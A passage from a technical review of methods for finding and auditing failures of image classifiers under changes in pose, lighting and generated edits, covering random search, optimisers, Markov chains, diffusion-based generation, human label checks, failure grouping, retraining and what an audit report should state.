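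The comparison between random search and gradient search isn't quite fair either. Both ran for 100 iterations, but random search tries one new pose per iteration, while gradient search needs 18 pictures per iteration to estimate a gradient for nine pose numbers. With the same number of pictures, random search might have done as well. The 50 labels were also the most common errors from an earlier random search, so random poses were already known to produce them.

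Inception-v3 was wrong in about 97% of random poses for the median object, so finding just any error required neither an optimiser nor a Markov chain. Rejection sampling keeps most draws when failures are that common. The paper also reports that AlexNet, an older network, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently got wrong. That result is less impressive given that AlexNet misclassified 99.7% of random poses of these objects.

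In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) removed one explanation for such failures, that the classifier has never seen strange poses, by training networks on about half a million rendered pictures with uniformly random cameras and lights and testing them on the same range of conditions. They described the camera with ten numbers and each of up to four lights with eleven.

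CMA-Search is an evolution strategy, which tries a group of random settings, keeps the more damaging ones and draws the next group around them. It needs no gradients. The search started from a correctly classified picture and looked for a nearby setting that caused an error. The table gives the size of the change as a percentage of the camera's range.

| Network | Accuracy on random scenes | Error found by moving the camera | Average change | Error found by changing the light |
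|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% |

Madan and colleagues conclude that the problem is far worse for transformers, the newer type of network in the last three rows. But the networks most vulnerable to camera changes are also the least accurate on random scenes, and the order is almost the same in both columns. The transformers may have learned this task less well. Comparing networks of equal accuracy would show whether the type of network matters.

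They also looked for a pattern in the camera settings of misclassified pictures and found no clear one. A chain is most useful when failures form a few compact regions that it can explore once it reaches them. If failures are common and scattered, as they were here, independent draws find them quickly, and a list of their settings explains little.

In a more recent test, an optimiser beat random search. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that locate screws for a robot that takes laptops apart. Its program, PROBE, adds a soft-edged coloured patch to the picture, with seven numbers setting the patch's position, radius, softness and colour. PROBE uses a genetic algorithm to search for small, faint patches that lower the network's confidence and the accuracy of the boxes it draws around screws. Across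 three networks, 10.4% to 26.3% of PROBE's patches caused failures, compared with 1.5% to 9.9% of random patches.

Neither range measures how often the robot would fail at work. PROBE's figures are high because it searches for failures, and the random patches follow a uniform prior that nobody has matched to real scratches and reflections. At the random failure rates, an auditor would need 10 to 67 independent draws to find each failure, so a Markov chain would probably save little computation.

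### Optimising a whole distribution

The line between optimisers and samplers isn't sharp, because an optimiser can also fit a probability distribution. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, did this for viewpoints. Their method looks for a distribution q that makes

E_q[J(θ)] + λ·H(q)

as large as possible. J measures how badly the classifier does, and H is the entropy, which is larger when q is more spread out. Without the entropy term, q would shrink to the single worst viewpoint. With it, and no restriction on the shape of q, the best solution is

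q(θ) ∝ exp(J(θ)/λ)

which is a target distribution like those that Markov chains use. If J is the logarithm of Fawzi and Frossard's f(θ) and λ is 1, the solution is exactly their target.

In practice, q must have a simple shape so that a program can fit it. A single normal distribution can't cover two distant failure regions without also covering the safe views between them. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises ViewFool for failing to find diverse viewpoints. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues replaced ViewFool's distribution with a mixture of normal distributions. A Markov chain isn't limited to simple shapes, but it can still stay in one region.

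A fitted distribution has two practical advantages over a chain: it can supply any number of independent viewpoints, and its density is known, so it can also serve as the proposal for importance sampling. ViewFool's viewpoints became ImageNet-V, a fixed test set of 10,000 pictures of 100 objects. Accuracy on such a set is useful for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't estimate their average robustness, because the viewpoints were chosen to cause errors.

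### Are newer networks still vulnerable?

The error rates that Alcorn and colleagues reported are for networks from before 2019 and shouldn't be applied to current ones, but newer networks still have trouble with difficult viewpoints. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) ranked views of 3D objects by difficulty and found that the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of CLIP dropped steeply on the harder ones.

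They reduced the drop by generating other views of the object and classifying the one that CLIP and an image generator score as most typical. An auditor does the opposite and searches for views that cause errors. The method gave about 50% higher accuracy on difficult views. An audit therefore has to include any such step, since the whole system may correctly classify an object from a viewpoint that the network alone misclassifies.

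None of the studies in this section tested the large commercial models of late 2026, which answer questions about images as well as text. Their sensitivity to pose and lighting may be quite different from that of the models the studies did test.

### Pictures without a 3D model

An image generator replaces the renderer, so an auditor can combine it with a grid, an optimiser or a Markov chain. The auditor can give a diffusion model a photograph and a written instruction, such as "make the car in front green and leave everything else unchanged". The model can also change the weather or replace the background.

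*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a search for networks that control cars or guide rovers. The user writes down a requirement, for example that the car must not accelerate if a vehicle is close in front in the same lane. The user also provides a tree of features that shouldn't matter, such as the colour and type of that vehicle.

1. Edit one broad feature in pictures that the network handles correctly.
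2. Run the network on the edited pictures and keep those that violate the requirement.
3. Ask a second network, which can describe images in words, what changed in those pictures.
4. Group similar descriptions, and test the most common ones as separate features in the next round.

The test for each feature used ten edits of each of 100 pictures. Making the vehicle in front green made the car break the rule in 39.7% of tests, compared with 11.3% for blue and 10.5% for a truck. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5%, less than green alone, so combining two harmful features doesn't always raise the failure rate. The program also identified teal as a problem, although it wasn't on the user's list of colours. In pictures from Mars, adding a dust storm made a network overlook big rocks in 2.4% of tests.

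On average, 93.4% of the edited pictures still met the condition in the requirement, and 16.3% of the tests failed. The 16.3% depends on which features the users chose and excludes combinations for which the first round of edits produced no failures, so it isn't a failure rate for any realistic set of conditions. If every picture that no longer met the condition had also counted as a failure, only about 10% of the remaining tests would be real failures. Mozumder and colleagues inspected some of the doubtful pictures and concluded that their automatic check was too strict, so invalid pictures probably inflated the failure rate by less than this.

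The generator may cause failures even when the edited picture meets the condition. The driving network had learned from a simulator, and an edited background may differ from the simulator's pictures in style as well as content. With new backgrounds, the network passed only 36.3% of tests in which it should accelerate, and 9.7% and 14.4% of tests for two requirements not to steer left. But it never broke the rule against accelerating towards a close vehicle. The same pattern would appear if the network slowed down and steered left whenever a picture looked unfamiliar. A simple control would be to have the editor reproduce each picture without changes and count how many copies cause failures.

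### When the generator draws the wrong thing

Some methods use the classifier to steer the generator while it makes a picture. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) starts from noise and a category, such as "cat". At each denoising step, the method estimates the finished picture and shifts it in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Large shifts can turn the cat into something else, so the method also rewards pictures that CLIP scores as similar to the word "cat".

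They tested this on ResNet-50 with a collection of photographs in 60 categories, changing the strength of the push towards errors:

| Strength of push | Share of pictures misclassified |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 21.4% |
| 10 | 40.2% |
| 20 | 58.8% |
| 50 | 73.8% |

The error rate depends so strongly on this setting that the rate alone is little evidence about the classifier. Yu and colleagues noticed many more pictures that no longer showed the intended category above a strength of 20, and they chose 10 for this collection. At that strength, raising the reward for similarity from zero to its highest tested value cut the error rate from 41.3% to 15.9%. Some of the errors that disappeared may have been badly drawn objects that the classifier was right to reject, while others may have been real failures that were lost because the pictures became more typical.

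Indirect evidence suggests that most of the labels are right. Adding the pictures to the training data raised ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.4% to 79.7%, while pictures from an earlier method, AdvDiff, left it unchanged. But an audit still needs people to check a random sample of the apparent failures, because a few wrong labels that do little harm in training can ruin an estimate of how often a rare failure occurs.

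Suppose a generator draws the wrong object in one of every 1,000 pictures, and a classifier fails on one of every 100,000 correctly drawn pictures. Then about 99% of the apparent failures are the generator's mistakes. A better search doesn't solve this, because it finds both kinds of failure. The problem gets worse as classifiers improve, because real failures become rarer while the generator's mistakes stay just as common.

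Pushing a generator towards errors also changes how often each kind of picture appears, so the results don't follow a known target distribution. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to correct this, called DireSMC. The method steers a population of unfinished pictures together, gives each one a weight that compensates for the steering, copies those with high weights, and moves the copies with MCMC steps. The weights also provide an estimate of the event's probability. Poor steering makes this estimate less precise, but it stays correct on average.

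DireSMC was tested on a mixture of normal distributions with known answers and on a climate model that generates weather. For hot and dry extremes with probabilities from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, it was between 9 and 1,413 times faster than independent draws. The tests didn't include an image classifier. For a classifier, the event could be a wrong label, and DireSMC would estimate its probability among the image generator's pictures, including the badly drawn ones.

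### Choosing a method

| Method | What it returns | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | A map | Multiplies with every factor | Regions between its points |
| Independent draws | A fair sample and an estimate of P | About 1/P classifier runs per failure | Regions with little prior probability |
| Optimiser | The worst or nearest failure it can find | Often tens to thousands of runs | Other failure regions |
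| Markov chain | Failures in proportion to the target | Many runs in sequence | Regions it never enters |
| Guided generator | Realistic failures without 3D models | About 9 seconds per picture for Yu and colleagues | Anything it can't draw |

An auditor who needs only one failure should try a few hundred random settings, then an optimiser. If each picture takes minutes to make, Bayesian optimisation, which the runway test used, is a good choice because it picks each new setting with a statistical model. Singhal and colleagues report that it typically finds good solutions in 50 to 100 evaluations, whereas a chain usually needs many more.

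A grid is the best way to map where the classifier fails when there are up to two factors, or three if rendering each picture takes little compute. With more factors, random draws can still show the effect of each factor or pair of factors, but no method can map every combination with a practical amount of compute. Independent draws are the simplest way to estimate the probability of failure, unless failures are very rare. The auditor then needs splitting or importance sampling.

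Optimisers and chains can both use gradients, so having gradients shouldn't decide between them. Whether the gradients are reliable matters more. If they come from a differentiable renderer, the results of Alcorn and colleagues are a reason to compare gradient-based search with random search first.

MCMC is therefore the better choice under a fairly narrow set of conditions: the auditor wants many different failures in proportion to a stated prior, there are too many factors for a grid, failures are too rare to collect by independent draws, and images can be produced quickly enough for thousands of runs in sequence. The failures should also form regions large enough for a chain to move around in.

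No published study seems to compare a grid, an optimiser, a Markov chain and a generator on the same classifier. Alcorn and colleagues compared random search with gradient searches, and Isaku and colleagues compared a genetic algorithm with random search, but neither study included a Markov chain. These recommendations therefore rest on calculations and separate experiments.

An auditor can also combine the methods. Suppose there are six factors, a picture takes 0.1 seconds, P is one in 10,000 and the auditor wants 200 failures. Independent draws would take about 56 hours. A grid with ten values per factor would take 28 hours and contain only about 100 failures. The auditor can make independent draws until ten failures turn up, then start a chain from each. The draws take about three hours. If the chains accept only failures and need 100 steps per independent sample, 200 samples take another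 33 minutes.

Because the ten starting points are a fair sample of failures, each region gets the right share of the final collection on average, even if no chain crosses between regions. The chains add detail within regions, but the estimated shares are only as precise as ten draws allow. A region with 5% of all failure probability has about a 60% chance of being absent from the starting points, in which case it would probably be absent from the whole collection too.

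## How do the samples become an audit, and what may be concluded from them?

A search returns a set of nuisance settings, each with its altered image and the classifier's answer. The program counts an answer as an error if it differs from the original image's label, so the first step after sampling is to check that people still give the altered image that label. A strong rotation may have turned a 6 into a 9. The original image may also have been mislabeled, in which case the chain will find "failures" at almost every setting.

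### Do people still see the original label?

Wrong labels are common among apparent errors even in ordinary test sets. The MNIST classifier that Booth and colleagues studied apparently misclassified 84 of the 10,000 test images with at least 85% confidence. They relabelled those 84 by hand and judged that 60 had been mislabelled, which left 24 real errors. Without this check, the measured rate of confident errors would have been 3.5 times as high. The exact number depends on their judgement, and their counts for Fashion-MNIST are inconsistent. Of the 93 images they checked, they report 42 as mislabelled in the main text and 52 in the appendix. Mislabelled images are common among confident errors because a good classifier gives high confidence to the correct class, which counts as an error when the label is wrong. A search for low true-class confidence collects them for the same reason.

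In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call a test image valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the classifier's list. A valid image doesn't have to look realistic or keep its original label. They compared two automatic validity checks with the judgement of 220 people and found 78% agreement. But these checks only measure whether an image resembles the training data, so a 6 that has become a perfect 9 would pass.

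Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured how many apparent failures survive a human check. They searched the latent variables of image generators for misclassified pictures and had two people judge each one. These are their results for the larger of two step sizes:

| Generator and subject | Misclassified | Valid | Valid with the original label |
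|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, digits | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| GAN, digits | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| Diffusion model, digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| Diffusion model, teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Diffusion model, pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Only 12 of the 87 digits from the diffusion model were confirmed failures. The true number may be somewhat higher, because an image counted as valid only if both viewers thought so. Mild changes to a photograph or a 3D scene should preserve the label more often than steps through a generator's latent space, but a chain that favours low confidence will drift towards the extremes the prior allows.

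Before the search, an auditor can reduce the problem by asking people which changes they tolerate and limiting the prior to those. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured this tolerance for pictures of cars, using about 2,000 participants and eight changes such as blur, brightness and frost. They measured each change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1. They estimated that human accuracy holds up to 0.84 for frost, so they require a classifier's accuracy to hold over the same range. The scale suits changes in noise, blur and colour, but not rotation or occlusion, which would need a separate experiment.

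After the search, viewers should label the altered images without seeing the originals or the classifier's answers, and should be able to choose "none of these". They should also see some images that the program counted as correct, because if a 6 has become a 9 and the classifier still answers "6", the program records an error as a success. A random sample is enough to correct the totals. If viewers confirm 80 of 100 independent failures, the share of recorded failures that are real is between about 72% and 88%, with 95% confidence.

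### Showing the samples

The simplest display is a sheet of altered images with the classifier's answer above each, like those Fawzi and Frossard printed. The auditor should take the images from well-separated steps of the chain and pick them at random, because the most striking ones are rarely typical.

A histogram of each factor shows where the failures lie, but only a comparison with the prior shows where the classifier is weak. For a fair sample of failures,

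(share of failures in a bar) / (share of the prior in that bar) = (failure rate in that bar) / P

where P is the overall failure probability. Suppose 60% of the failures happen in daylight and 40% at dusk. If the prior puts 90% of scenes in daylight, the ratios are 0.67 and 4, so the classifier is six times as likely to fail at dusk, although most of its failures happen by day.

Single-factor histograms can hide a failure that needs two conditions at once. Suppose a classifier fails on cars seen from the side in dim light and, because of glare, on cars seen from the front in bright light. The four combinations of light and view are equally likely under the prior, and 100 failures fall like this:

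| | Front view | Side view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Dim light | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The histograms for light and view both have 50 failures in each half. This matches the prior, so an auditor who looked only at the histograms would conclude that neither factor matters. If the dim side view were the only failure, every sample would be dim and from the side, and the histograms would show it, but here the glare failure evens out the counts.

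A plot of the two factors together shows both groups at once. With nine factors there are 36 such plots, few enough for a person to look through. But there are also 84 combinations of three factors, and a failure that needs three conditions may not be visible in any of the 36 plots, just as this one is not visible in the histograms.

A table of the classifier's wrong predictions for each class can suggest a cause that a drop in accuracy alone doesn't reveal. Leclerc and colleagues used 3DB to cover everyday objects with the skins of animals such as zebras and crocodiles. Accuracy fell by 90 to 95% on views that ResNet-18 had previously classified correctly, with little difference between the skins. When they tabulated the predictions by texture and object, the predictions usually fitted the texture better than the shape. The pitcher was an exception, as its most common prediction was "vase"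 whatever its texture.

### What changes when the correct answers are removed

Removing the correctly classified samples, as Fawzi and Frossard did, changes what a plot of the samples shows. In the earlier example of a car that the classifier mislabels only beyond 112°, about nine of 1,000 samples are failures. A histogram of all 1,000 azimuths looks almost like the prior because it shows where the classifier is at all uncertain, while a histogram of the nine failures shows only where it is wrong. Presenting the nine failures without mentioning the other 991 samples also makes the classifier look far worse than it is.

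The remaining failures also over-represent those with lower true-class confidence, because the target gives them more weight. The auditor therefore has to weight each failure by 1/(1 − confidence) before comparing a histogram with the prior.

The removed samples are also useful for estimating P. If w is 1/(1 − confidence) for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, then

P = (1 − μ) · (average of w over all samples, including the correct ones)

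In the car example, 1 − μ is about 0.0101, and 0.89% of the samples are failures, each with a weight of 1/0.90. The formula gives 0.0101 × 0.0089/0.90, or 0.0001, which is correct. It requires a separate estimate of μ and a chain that has covered the target, and a reader who receives only the filtered failures can't use it.

### Grouping failures into describable modes

A description such as "fails on side views in dim light" is more useful to a developer than 500 pictures of failures. Researchers call a group of images that share a description and an unusually high error rate an error slice. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, requires the error rate within a class to be much higher for images with the attribute than for images without it. Checking this requires correctly classified images as well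 as failures. Even if 70% of the failures happen at dusk, the error rate at dusk also depends on how many dusk scenes the classifier got right.

After a nuisance search, grouping the samples is fairly easy because the program has recorded every setting. The auditor can cluster the settings and describe each cluster by its ranges, such as "elevation above 80° and light power below 0.3". Ordinary photographs come without these records, and most recent research addresses this harder case. Some methods cluster the network's internal features, but the resulting groups are hard to name. Others tag each image and test combinations of tags, which soon number in the thousands.

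*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write possible causes of errors as sentences, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well the sentence describes it. The program keeps the sentence only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. In a test on object detector failures, it kept a sentence about dumpsters that look like trucks and dropped one about very distant cars because the errors showed no consistent trend.

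The method produced 102 descriptions. Of these, 74% matched a failure pattern that human experts had defined, and together they covered 90% of the experts' patterns. An earlier method based on tags produced 3,666 combinations, of which 36% matched a pattern, and together they covered 71% of the patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the descriptions and judged the matches, so its judgments may be biased towards its own style of description.

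Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* to explanations from a separate language model, because such explanations have no direct connection to how the classifier reached its answer. Their alternative works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" in a picture of a mole, and then compute the label from those predictions alone. The method groups errors that involve similar concept mistakes. To name a group, it changes one predicted concept at a time and picks the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to the group. This bases the description on the model's own calculation, but most image classifiers aren't concept bottleneck models.

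Konforti and colleagues also rank the groups so developers can start with the most informative ones. A group scores higher if its members receive the same wrong label and have similar concept predictions, and very small groups lose points. In an audit based on a Markov chain, however, a group may be large only because the chain got stuck there.

Some descriptions will fit by luck, whichever method produces them. If an auditor tests 102 descriptions at the usual 5% threshold and none reflects a real pattern of failure, about five will still pass. To guard against this, the auditor can draw new settings from the prior, some that match the description and some that don't, and compare the classifier's error rates on the two groups.

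### Changing one thing

A description of where failures happen does not establish why they happen. To test a suspected cause, the auditor changes only that factor and keeps the rest of the scene the same. For the dim side views, the auditor raises only the light. If the classifier then recognises most of the cars, the dim light was necessary for the failure. Turning the cars to face the camera in the same dim light tests whether the side view was also necessary.

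Booth and colleagues did this with a CLEVR scene made up of cylinders and cubes, in which the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was one sphere. They computed a saliency map, which marks the pixels where small changes would most affect the classifier's score. It highlighted a small red cylinder. When they removed it and rendered the scene again, the classifier's confidence that there was one sphere fell to 0.1%.

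The removal is much stronger evidence than the map. In another scene, which contained cones, the classifier also wrongly reported one sphere. The map mainly highlighted a red cone and a blue cylinder, but removing either of them left the answer unchanged. The cause was a grey cone that the map had only faintly marked. A saliency map describes the effect of tiny changes to pixels, so it can't show what would happen if a whole object were removed. It also doesn't show whether the object's colour, shape or position matters.

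Removing the red cylinder also removed its shadow and reflections and left the scene with one object fewer, so this test leaves some questions open too. A good control is to remove the other objects in turn. Booth and colleagues did this for the scene in which the classifier detected a cube that wasn't there, and removing the shiny red cylinder lowered the confidence most. To find out which property causes the mistake, they could have made the cylinder blue or matt, or moved it. They would also need many scenes to show that the classifier generally confuses red cylinders with other shapes.

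Leclerc and colleagues used a 3DB display to form a hypothesis, which they then tested. 3DB can colour each part of an object's surface by the classifier's accuracy on the views where that part is visible. For the coffee mug, accuracy was lower when the inside was visible. They noticed that mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, and suspected that the classifier relied on the coffee. To test this, they rendered the mug from angles that showed the inside and filled it with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee.

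The predicted label stayed the same across all the liquids in only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The label "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted the predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". The liquid therefore affects the prediction, but showing that the training photographs are the reason would require training a second network on pictures of empty mugs. The 20.7% may exaggerate the effect, since the classifier had trouble with this 3D mug even in easy poses, and an uncertain prediction changes easily.

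### Retraining, and searching again

Fawzi and Frossard suggested that developers could retrain a classifier on the failures the sampler finds, but they didn't test it. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar repair, although they found the failures by examining labelled photographs and not with a Markov chain. Their program looks for rare attributes for which the classifier's accuracy is below average, such as red hair when the task is to recognise whether a person wears lipstick. A diffusion model then edits training photographs to add the attribute, and a model that processes both images and text discards edits that lack the attribute or no longer fit the original label. Between 70% and 80% of the edits pass.

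| Task (ResNet-18) | Images added | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Weak groups before | Weak groups after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1,000 | 90.68% | 91.69% | 10 | 4 |
| Ten kinds of object | 100 | 71.81% | 74.08% | 13 | 7 |

The repair helped overall but left several weak groups. The counts of weak groups are less reliable than the accuracies. A group could count as weak if its accuracy was just one percentage point below average. In the lipstick task, a rare group has at most 1,000 validation images, so its accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points or more. Some groups would therefore enter or leave the list after any retraining. Xu and colleagues also used the same validation images to find the weak groups and to measure the repair. This biases the result towards improvement, because a group that looked weak partly by bad luck will tend to look better the next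 time.

For objects with a fabric texture, accuracy rose from 65.85% to 75.61%. These percentages match 27 and 31 correct answers out of 41, so the gain may be just four more pictures classified correctly. Retraining without the new images and measuring the result on photographs not used in the diagnosis would be helpful controls.

Adding images of a group that isn't weak can lower accuracy on that group. A version of CLIP was weak on people with yellow hair but not on people with red hair. Adding edited pictures with yellow hair raised accuracy on the yellow-haired group by 5.14 points, while adding pictures with red hair lowered accuracy on the red-haired group by 0.81 points.

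Zhang and colleagues repaired a bicycle detector by giving more weight to training images in which a person partly hides the bicycle. Its average precision, a score out of 100, rose from 27.20 to 33.59, while ordinary further training on pictures of bicycles raised it only to 28.58. But the repair also used a different training method, which emphasises groups with high error. Running that method with randomly chosen groups would show how much of the gain came from finding the right failure.

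After a repair, the auditor has to search again with new chains. Testing the retrained classifier on the old samples may only show that it has memorised them, especially if they are a thousand near-copies from one chain. The failure region may also have moved a few degrees, or a new one may have appeared. The new search should use the same prior and target, and the auditor should estimate μ and P again from fresh draws.

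### What a report should state

Readers can't interpret a collection of failures without knowing how it came about. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Formula and limits for every factor | Azimuth normal, mean 0°, standard deviation 30° |
| Target | Formula, with any powers or tolerances | Prior × (1 − confidence)² |
| Sampler | Proposal, step sizes, acceptance rate | Normal steps of 20°, 45% accepted |
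| Chains | Number, starting points, burn-in, convergence checks for each factor | 8 chains started from the prior, first 500 steps of each discarded |
| Budget | Classifier runs and stopping rule | 5,000 steps per chain, fixed in advance |
| Filtering | Number of samples left after each step | 36,000 samples, 2,100 with wrong labels |
| Label check | Who looked, what they saw, how many they confirmed | Two viewers, 85 of 100 confirmed |

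The stopping rule matters because an auditor who keeps sampling until the pictures look interesting will report more failures than one who stops at a fixed number of samples. Booth and colleagues ran one CLEVR search, for five non-existent cubes, for 1,500 samples instead of the usual 500. They state this exception, so readers can account for it.

### A different prior, a different ranking

The prior can decide which failure a developer should fix first. Suppose a company wants to use one car classifier in an underground car park and on an open road. The classifier has three failure modes, and the failure rate within each is the same in both places:

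| Failure mode | Failure rate in these conditions | Share of scenes, car park | Failures per 10,000 scenes, car park | Share of scenes, road | Failures per 10,000 scenes, road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view in dim light | 40% | 10% | 400 | 1% | 40 |
| View from above | 90% | 2% | 180 | 0.1% | 9 |
| Front view with glare | 60% | 0.5% | 30 | 5% | 300 |

Glare is the least frequent failure in the car park and the most frequent on the road. The view from above has the highest failure rate in both places, but it is too rare to be the most frequent failure in either. A report should therefore give the failure rate within each mode as well as the total, so that readers with a different prior can calculate their own ranking.

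If the auditor has stored the settings, importance sampling can often give the totals under a new prior without a new search. But it can't add information. An audit of 10,000 car park scenes would contain about 30 glare failures, whereas the same number of road scenes would contain about 300. The reweighted estimate for the road would still be based on only those 30 failures, so its standard error would be about 18%.

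### When the search finds nothing

Booth and colleagues warn that finding no bad samples doesn't mean a classifier has no defects, and that people may trust it too much when none are found. In their own experiments, for example, they looked for images that the classifier confidently and wrongly described as containing two cylinders. They found none among 15,000 CLEVR test images, but their sampler then produced such scenes.

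If 5,000 independent draws contain no failure, the 3/n limit puts P below about 0.06% under that prior. The limit doesn't hold for a chain of 5,000 steps, which may never have come near a failure region. Neither result applies to conditions outside the nuisance space, such as snow when the audit varied only camera and light.

When a search finds no failures, the auditor can test it by planting some. The auditor adds a few lines of code that make the classifier's confidence collapse in a small, randomly placed region, then runs the same search without using the region's location. If the search finds 18 of 20 regions planted this way, it would probably have found most natural failures of similar size and shape, whereas finding only three would make the original empty result weak evidence that no such failures exist.

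### From rendered scenes to real photographs

A failure in a rendered scene may be caused by the renderer. To test this, Leclerc and colleagues used a real studio room and a set of objects for which they had 3D models. They searched through poses and positions in a virtual version of the room, and for each object chose five scenes that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it got wrong. They then set up the same scenes in the real room, using a phone app to match the object's position to the rendering, and photographed them.

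In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement was higher for objects such as the bowl, mug and sandal than for metallic ones such as the hammer and drill, possibly because the reflections in the 3D models were less accurate. With ten scenes per object, a single photograph changes an object's agreement by ten percentage points, so the differences between objects are uncertain.

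Agreement of 85% is enough to make a rendered failure worth investigating, but not enough to apply the failure probability from renderings to photographs. Suppose the classifier's result on a photograph differs from its result on the matching rendering 15% of the time, whether it succeeds or fails on the rendering. If it fails on 1% of the rendered scenes, its expected failure rate on photographs is 0.01 × 0.85 + 0.99 × 0.15, or about 16%. Nearly all of those failures would be in scenes where it succeeded on the rendering. The successes that Leclerc and colleagues picked may not be typical, so the real rate could be much lower, but an auditor can't assume that it is close to 1%.

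To support a claim about real use, the auditor therefore has to photograph predicted successes as well as predicted failures, and far more successes if failures are rare. The prior also has to match the conditions where the classifier will be used. For a car park, the auditor could record light levels and camera angles for a few weeks and fit the prior to them. A random sample of labelled photographs from the same cameras would give a direct estimate of the failure rate to compare with the estimate from the renderings.
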